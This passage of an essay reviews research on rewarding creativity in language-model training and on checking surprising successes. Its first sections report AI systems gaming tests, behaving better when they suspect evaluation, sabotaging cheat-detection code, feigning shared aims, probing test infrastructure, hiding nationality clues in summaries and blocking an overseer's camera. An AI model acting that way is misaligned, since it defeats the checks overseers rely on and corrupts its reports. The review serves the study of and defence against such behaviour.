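Low rates are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) took a task with an obvious shortcut and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very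 tentative. If the result holds up, a model can score well partly by behaving differently in tests, as Ofria's organisms did.

### How cheating spreads

A trainer who rewards unusual successes will reward some exploits by mistake. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what else a model learns when its exploits are rewarded. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, and the model learned to cheat, as they expected.

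It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it used tools.

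When the instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but mostly didn't misbehave elsewhere. The researchers call giving such instructions inoculation prompting. One plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to act like a wrongdoer in general if the model associates it with wrongdoing, but not if it is permitted. Since MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the tricks in advance and used tasks where the tricks would work, their results show what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

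Exploits can also spread from one agent to another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of which could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as having failed review. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents shown an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

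This matters for search systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which put earlier successes into the model's prompt. If an exploit is saved as one of those successes, hundreds of later attempts could copy it. Vaid's results suggest that the operator should delete the exploit, because marking it as rejected would not be enough.

### Checking surprising successes

A second verifier helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first's, and they often won't if the same people write both. If an exploit has a 10% chance of passing each of two independent verifiers, it has only a 1% chance of passing both. But the pair also rejects more new solutions that work, almost 10% of them if each verifier wrongly rejects 5%. The model can also learn to exploit a second verifier that affects the reward, so a trainer needs another that she keeps out of training.

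*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting exploits in programming tasks where agents could easily hard-code test answers or edit the test files. A judge model worked very well in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The unclear cases matter more for creativity, because a judge that flags whatever looks strange would catch more exploits but also reject the solutions that the novelty bonus was meant to encourage.

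Limits on means can be instructions or physical barriers. Instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models which behaviour was prohibited on cybersecurity tasks and what would follow if they cheated, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more than before, and much of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A barrier such as making the tests unreadable is harder to ignore, and it doesn't restrict creativity, because no worthwhile solution requires reading them. Broader limits do restrict it. A ban on stored answers would rule out the table, but it would also rule out the precomputed values that programmers store to make programs faster. A rule that robots must walk on their feet would have excluded the elbow gait.

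People can judge intent better than any fixed rule, but they can't read everything. A training run with 7,500 problems, eight attempts at each and 20 passes through the data produces 1.2 million attempts. Reviewing only the most unusual 1%, at five minutes each, would take 1,000 hours. Reviewers would also need to read closely. peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly marked some runs as cheating, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions seemed so honest. On closer reading, the numbers in that account differed from those used in the code.

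One way to limit the damage is to reward correctness immediately but withhold a separate novelty bonus until the solution passes a further check. Until then, an exploit would receive no more reward than under plain GRPO. But this also delays the bonus for a real discovery, perhaps until after the model has stopped producing that solution.

### Approving steps before their results are known

Some exploits take several steps, and the early ones look harmless by themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces those early steps because of the reward that follows. *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a method that breaks this link. Each step is reinforced only according to

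immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. What actually happens later has no effect on the score.

Consider a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes those tests. With invented figures, the first step might score as follows:

| First step | Chance that the program passes | Overseer's approval |
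|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 60% | 0.9 |
| One trivial test | 100% | 0.2 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial test because it leads to more reward, while MONA favours thorough tests. The overseer only has to recognise that a single trivial test is poor work; she doesn't have to detect or even imagine an exploit.

In one experiment, a language model wrote programs and the tests used to reward them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward overstated how good the programs were. With MONA, where approval for the tests came from another model, its programs were correct more often. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then used the summaries to decide on the applications. The reward was biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to embed hidden clues to nationality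 in the summaries, but MONA did not.

The third experiment used a simulated agent that pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. Its designers wanted it to deliver only one box, and a camera was meant to stop it after that. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then deliver more. With MONA, it delivered one box and did not block the camera. These were small tasks with a known exploit, and the overseer's approval was good enough to guide the agent. That may not be true of harder tasks.

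An agent trained with MONA misses solutions whose early steps the overseer can't recognize as useful. In a deceptive maze, an overseer who judged progress by distance to the exit would disapprove of the first steps along the real route. An overseer with a professional Go player's expectations might likewise have given AlphaGo's move 37 little approval, and under MONA the later win would not have increased the reward for that move.

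How much is lost this way depends on the size of a step. In the experiments with language models, a step was a whole piece of text. If a complete solution to a quadratic is one step, the verifier can reward it immediately, and the model can still use a method that no overseer foresaw. The answer table also fits into one step, so MONA would not prevent it. *MONA* presents this as a deliberate tradeoff, in which trainers accept single-step exploits because they are easier to deal with than multi-step ones.

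A trainer can also choose how much the model learns to plan ahead from approval and how much from actual results. In Go, a player can't tamper with the result, so there is little reason to give up moves whose value becomes clear only from the result. Relying on approval makes more sense for an agent that works for days on a computer where it could reach the program that scores it.

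## Does rewarded creativity carry over to general problem-solving?

Even a trainer who catches every exploit may end up with a model that is inventive only on the kind of problem she trained it on. Suppose she has rewarded a model for solving quadratics in unusual ways. She might then make any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- The model now uses more methods on quadratics. She can check this by counting its correct methods on new quadratics before and after training.
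- The model has also improved at other tasks, such as geometry. To show this, she has to test it on tasks that never earned a reward and compare it with a model that trained for just as long on an ordinary reward.
- The model has found methods it didn't have before. For this she has to know what the original model could do, either because she controlled everything it learned from or because she gave it a very large number of attempts.

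Most experiments with novelty bonuses trained and tested models on mathematics, so they provide little evidence about other tasks. Eisenberger and Selbst found that children paid for making varied words later drew more original pictures, but comparable evidence for language models is scarce.

### A word game as training for creativity

Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, looked for transfer from rewarded creativity to general problem-solving using the board game Codenames. One player knows which words on the board are targets and gives a one-word clue to help teammates pick them out. "Platform", for example, could link chair, altar and stage. A good clue connects words that seem unrelated without pointing to the other words on the board. Anyone can count how many targets a clue led a teammate to choose, even though people may disagree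 about how clever it is.

The researchers simplified the game to single turns with two to six words on each side. To score a clue, they passed it to a second model, Gemini Flash-2.5, which could see the board but not which words were targets:

reward = share of targets guessed − share of non-targets guessed − share of guesses not on the board.

With four targets and four non-targets, a clue that leads to three targets and one non-target earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The model being trained also practised guessing from ready-made clues and was scored by the same rule.

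The reward formula has no term for novelty. At three of the four difficulty levels, all the targets came from a single topic, so the name of the topic was often a good clue. For the targets "tide", "wave" and "salt", the clue "ocean" could earn the full reward, and a more ingenious clue could not earn more. The study therefore tests whether practice at association carries over to other tasks, but not whether rewarding unusual associations would improve performance on them.

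Deshpande and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,680 examples. They then used ten creativity tasks:

- thinking of new uses for everyday objects, and listing ten words as unrelated as possible
- finding a word that links three others, and sorting 16 words into four groups (the *New York Times* puzzle Connections)
- interpreting metaphors, and explaining or choosing captions for *New Yorker* cartoons
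- solving practical problems with a limited set of tools
- writing short stories, and writing longer ones to an outline
- rating how strongly words relate to various concepts.

These tasks produced 23 measures. Four further benchmarks tested reasoning, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The arrows show scores before and after training:

| | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
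|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity measures that improved | 14 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Share of different words across 100 lists | 20.1% → 10.1% | 15.8% → 10.6% | 25.9% → 28.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% → 56.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 80.0% → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% → 33.3% | 56.7% → 63.3% | 73.3% → 73.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.4% → 47.0% | 52.5% → 54.5% | 61.1% → 59.1% |
| GSM8K | 88.1% → 89.2% | 94.3% → 94.2% | 95.1% → 95.0% |

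Deshpande and colleagues see a trade-off between precision and diversity that reverses as models get larger. The smaller models became better at reasoning but somewhat less creative, while the largest became more creative but slightly less accurate. They speculate that a small model earns most of its reward by becoming reliable on easy boards, whereas a larger model already solves those and has to search more widely to solve the rest.

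The evidence for this reversal is thin. Both smaller models improved on more than half of the creativity measures, and their clearest loss was in the variety of words they listed. The largest model's 13-point drop on AIME 2024 amounts to only four problems. Most of its creativity gains were also small. For example, its score for long stories, which a language model assigned, rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100.

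The largest model also got worse at Connections, one of the two tasks most like Codenames. After training, it reasoned for longer and more often broke the rule against putting a word in two groups (17 times, compared with 7 before). With reasoning turned off, it solved the same share of puzzles before and after training. Codenames had apparently taught it to reason for longer, which didn't help on Connections.

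Neither the study nor Singh and colleagues' work on associative thinking includes a comparison model trained for as long on another checkable task. Deshpande and colleagues note that other researchers have trained models on logic puzzles and board games and also reported gains on unrelated reasoning tests. Some of the study's improvement could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

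### Teaching variety before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model produces, so a trainer might make the model's output more varied before the rewards begin. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) did this with creative writing. A base model writes with more variety than its post-trained version but follows instructions less well, so the researchers combined the two on 4,000 writing prompts. The base model chose most of the words where the next word was uncertain, and the post-trained model supplied the punctuation and the more predictable words. Markers showed where the base model's passages began and ended. The researchers then fine-tuned the post-trained model on 12,000 of these texts, and it learned to insert the markers itself and write more freely between them.

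When people compared sets of stories from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they judged the fine-tuned version more creative 70.3% of the time. The researchers then took two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with this fine-tuning and one without, and trained both on mathematics with GRPO and an ordinary reward. The average accuracy over three runs was:

| Starting model | MATH, before RL | MATH, after RL | AMC, before RL | AMC, after RL |
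|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.4% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| Fine-tuned for creativity | 42.4% | 45.9% | 42.8% | 47.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised both models' MATH scores by 3.5 points, so the creative model already had its five-point lead before reinforcement learning began. On AMC, which wasn't part of the training, the creative model gained 5.0 points and the ordinary model gained only 0.6. Only the AMC result suggests that the creative model learned more from the same rewards, and Sahu and colleagues don't report how much the three runs differed.

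All these scores are surprisingly low. In the Codenames study, Qwen3-8B solved 80% of AIME 2024 before any extra training, and AIME is much harder than MATH. A likely explanation is that Sahu and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens during training, whereas Deshpande and colleagues allowed 16,384. If a similar limit applied in testing, a model could score higher just by finishing sooner, and fine-tuning on short pieces of writing might teach it to do that. Testing a model fine-tuned on equally short but less varied texts would help to settle this.

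In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) isolated the effect of variety better. From one pool of correct solutions, they selected two fine-tuning sets of the same size, one with varied reasoning and one with similar reasoning. A program measured similarity by comparing the kinds of steps in each solution and their order. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

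In one experiment, researchers tested OLMo3-7B, an open model, on puzzles that a program can generate and check. On puzzle types absent from fine-tuning, the version trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher in pass@8 than the other version. Across all the puzzles, it solved 1,133 that the other version missed and missed 53 that the other version solved. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in training. In another experiment, where one model had written all the candidate solutions, selecting varied solutions raised average pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

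Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety helps because GRPO needs groups that contain both successes and failures. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest produces no mixed groups, while a model that solves every problem half the time has the same average accuracy but produces mixed groups over 99% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the version trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy than the other version but produced mixed groups on more of the 64 mathematics problems (35 compared with 30). This difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak support.

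The lead of 16.9 points isn't evidence of transfer to unrewarded tasks, because reinforcement learning included the puzzle types that fine-tuning had left out. Another of their comparisons is closer to a test of transfer. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzle solutions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics. In one setting, the model scored 65.1% on MATH-500 when the solutions came from twelve teacher models and 34.1% when they all came from one. Variety in the puzzle solutions seems to have helped with mathematics, although the two sets of solutions may also have differed in quality.

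Neither CreativeInstruct nor the work by Zhang and colleagues rewarded variety, but both suggest that a varied model can learn more from an ordinary reward. That gives trainers a reason to preserve variety, though they might do so more easily by choosing better examples than by adding a bonus.

### Problems that need a different method

A model can do better on new tasks and still use only familiar methods. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with three types of mathematics problems, loosely based on Boden's kinds of creativity. Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems, and compositional problems require two skills that the model practised separately. Transformative problems look familiar, but the usual method fails or becomes impractical.

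For example, one training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. The model can solve it by working through the cases. The corresponding test problem is to count the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Listing cases no longer works well, but there is a short solution. Three letters make 3ⁿ words of length n, and the only ones that can't be formed are the three that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

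Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each type of test, with no bonus for novelty. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 on harder versions. The model usually improved little on problems that combined skills. For example, after training separately on finding greatest common divisors and polynomial roots, it was no better at problems that needed both.

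Accuracy on the transformative problems remained low, often at 0%. It rose by ten points in one setting, but there the model was still using the old method on variants simple enough to allow it. In the matrix-rank setting, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that called for a different approach. So an ordinary reward can make a model less flexible. It would be useful to repeat this experiment with a novelty bonus to see whether the loss disappears.

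Problems that require a new method are a demanding test, because the old method kept earning rewards throughout training and the model had no reason to look for another. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on problems that the original model never solved, first giving partial credit and later switching to a right-or-wrong reward. On some families of problems, the model went suddenly from failure to mastery, but it still did poorly on new problems that required a transformative change of method.

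Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, set up training so that the old method of applying one rule at a time would fail on harder problems. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and simple replacement rules, so they knew every kind of step it had seen. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the old method on the harder problems. The reward was 1 for reaching the right letter in the required format, even if the steps in between were invalid, and 0 otherwise.

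At first the model just got better at the known steps. After about 5,000 rounds of training, it began to use more shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", which combines the two rules above. By about 12,500 rounds, these shortcuts were more common than single steps. The original model had failed each of the 32 hardest test problems in all 1,024 attempts, but the trained model could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16.

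A model that only imitated its own successful attempts improved faster at first and then stalled, because it also copied the harmless invalid steps in those attempts. A model trained with GRPO also learned from failed attempts, where invalid steps were more common, and so made fewer invalid steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The model could apply them to new variables and to one pattern that training had never required.

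Whether RLVR adds abilities is disputed, and this is unusually strong evidence that it can, because the researchers controlled what the small model learned from. The reward for novelty was unnecessary here because the length limit made the familiar method fail. But every valid shortcut combines known rules, so it is closer to Boden's combinational creativity than to her transformational kind. By contrast, counting all the words and subtracting the exceptions is a different method from listing cases, not a shorter version of it.

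Some limits on creativity may arise before reinforcement learning begins. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever writes it has to think of "sneakers" before choosing the shoes and the spies, although the word comes last. In one artificial version of this problem, a model is trained on triples of two siblings followed by their shared parent, and must produce new valid triples. During ordinary next-token training, it can predict the parent from the two siblings, so it doesn't learn to choose the parent first. It then has to learn which siblings belong together pair by pair, which takes far more examples.

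Nagarajan and colleagues found that training a 2-billion-parameter model to predict several tokens at once raised the share of valid, original and distinct outputs nearly fivefold on tasks of this kind. They compared only supervised training methods and make no claim about reinforcement learning. A reward for the complete answer might teach a model to plan, since it doesn't grade each token separately, but the model would first have to produce some good riddles by chance.

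### Is reward enough?

Researchers also disagree about whether a general problem-solver needs a reward for creativity. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises the food it gets, for example, needs perception, memory and planning. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton proposed that AI agents learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as exam results or a user's heart rate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples of unexpected strategies, including some from games such as Go, and argues that reward-driven systems have already invented new knowledge.

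On this view, a hard enough goal makes creativity worthwhile without a special bonus. The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed are a small example. But the view only concerns what a successful reward-maximiser would need, and training may never produce one. A search can get stuck, as in the deceptive maze. Someone also has to supply an environment in which old methods keep failing. A fixed set of quadratics doesn't do this, because the quadratic formula solves them all.

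Edward Hughes and colleagues argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that an open-ended system has to keep producing outputs that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Outputs are novel if later ones become harder to predict from what the observer knows now, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier ones makes later ones easier to predict. Coin flips are not learnable, and a system that repeats a fixed stock of ideas stops producing novel outputs. The idea resembles Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress.

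Novelty that people can learn from may still be useless. A system could keep inventing board games with consistent and interesting rules and never solve a problem that anyone has. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what matters, so a trainer who adopts their definition still needs a standard for judging what is valuable.

Sutton gave a broader account of discovery in a 2026 talk, described in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. In his view, discovery requires producing many different ideas, evaluating them, and keeping the good ones to build on. Ordinary generative models can produce new ideas, but the good ones are lost if nothing tests them. He regards AlphaGo, the proof-writing system AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code as capable of real creativity because they can test what they produce.

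This account includes both novelty and reward, but it is too general to give a trainer much guidance. It fits biological evolution as well as FunSearch, and it doesn't specify how much variation to encourage or how to evaluate an idea that no program can test. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how far the approach extends beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests. Sutton also wants networks that keep learning instead of training once, but that may not always be necessary. In the search for a better Erdős bound, written notes worked at least as well as changing the weights.

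### Whether knowing less can help

Lehman and Stanley, who developed novelty search, have since studied whether a model's knowledge can hinder it. In *The Value of Not Knowing* (D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), they and two colleagues at the company Lila Sciences made models ignorant of one topic but left their other knowledge largely intact. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that left out the topic. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned an existing one for longer than usual on data without the topic, until it had forgotten much of what it knew.

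They then asked each model to solve problems in the topic it lacked knowledge of. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a mentor, developed each idea into a proposal, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored the results for novelty, usefulness and feasibility. When asked about cleaning teeth, the ordinary small model tended to suggest additions to existing products, such as a toothbrush with Bluetooth. The model without knowledge of the topic suggested a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around the mouth with the tongue. Telling the ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the topic was less effective.

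The benefit depended on the topic and the size of the model:

| Topic | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dental hygiene | More novel | More novel |
| Neuroevolution (evolving neural networks) | No clear difference | More novel |
| Vaccination | Not tested | More novel |
| Backpropagation (the standard way to compute updates to a neural network) | Not tested | No clear difference |

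D'Ambrosio and colleagues think the models failed on topics that were too difficult for their general ability. Nautilus reported that the ignorant models failed at neuroevolution, but only the smaller one did.

Nobody built or tested any of the proposals. An expert might reject the tongue stone out of prejudice, but she might also know why it wouldn't work. The mentor knew the topic, so the final proposals still relied on knowledge that the first model lacked. The experiment also didn't reward creativity. Its most practical lesson for trainers may be that ignorant models could supply unusual candidates, provided that a verifier or a laboratory then tests them. AlphaGo Zero also learned without human examples, but it could use the rules of Go to check which ideas worked.

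### What open mathematical problems can show

Unsolved problems are a better test of originality than benchmarks, because a model can't have learned a published solution. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that, in a run with a fixed budget, AI had solved two of 68 open problems associated with Erdős.

The following month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and judge whether the result is interesting.

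Epoch reports a success rate of about 3% on a fixed list of problems, while OpenAI reports a count of manuscripts. Converting that count to a success rate would require knowing how many problems the model attempted. The two results also involve different problems and budgets, so Epoch's low success rate doesn't contradict OpenAI's large count.

These results fit more than one position on discovery. Mathematics has unusually strict tests, so success there supports Sutton's emphasis on evaluation and is what Silver and his colleagues would expect. It is weaker evidence about open-endedness, because mathematicians had already posed the problems and the system didn't have to find worthwhile new questions. The results also show that broad knowledge doesn't prevent a model from solving open problems, although a model with less knowledge might have found different solutions.

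These results also don't show that anyone rewarded creativity. The leading laboratories have published little about the rewards they use to train their strongest models. A model might solve an open problem because it knows an obscure theorem, because it makes thousands of attempts, or because an ordinary reward made its reasoning more reliable. AlphaEvolve, for example, improved its Erdős bound without any change to its models' weights. TTT-Discover's records came mostly from familiar techniques, so mathematicians would also have to examine the proofs before calling the methods new.

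To test whether a reward for creativity helps, a laboratory could train the same model with and without the reward, then give both versions the same budget on the same open problems. Epoch's set of 68 problems would probably be too small for this, because if one version solved two and the other solved four, the difference could easily be due to chance.
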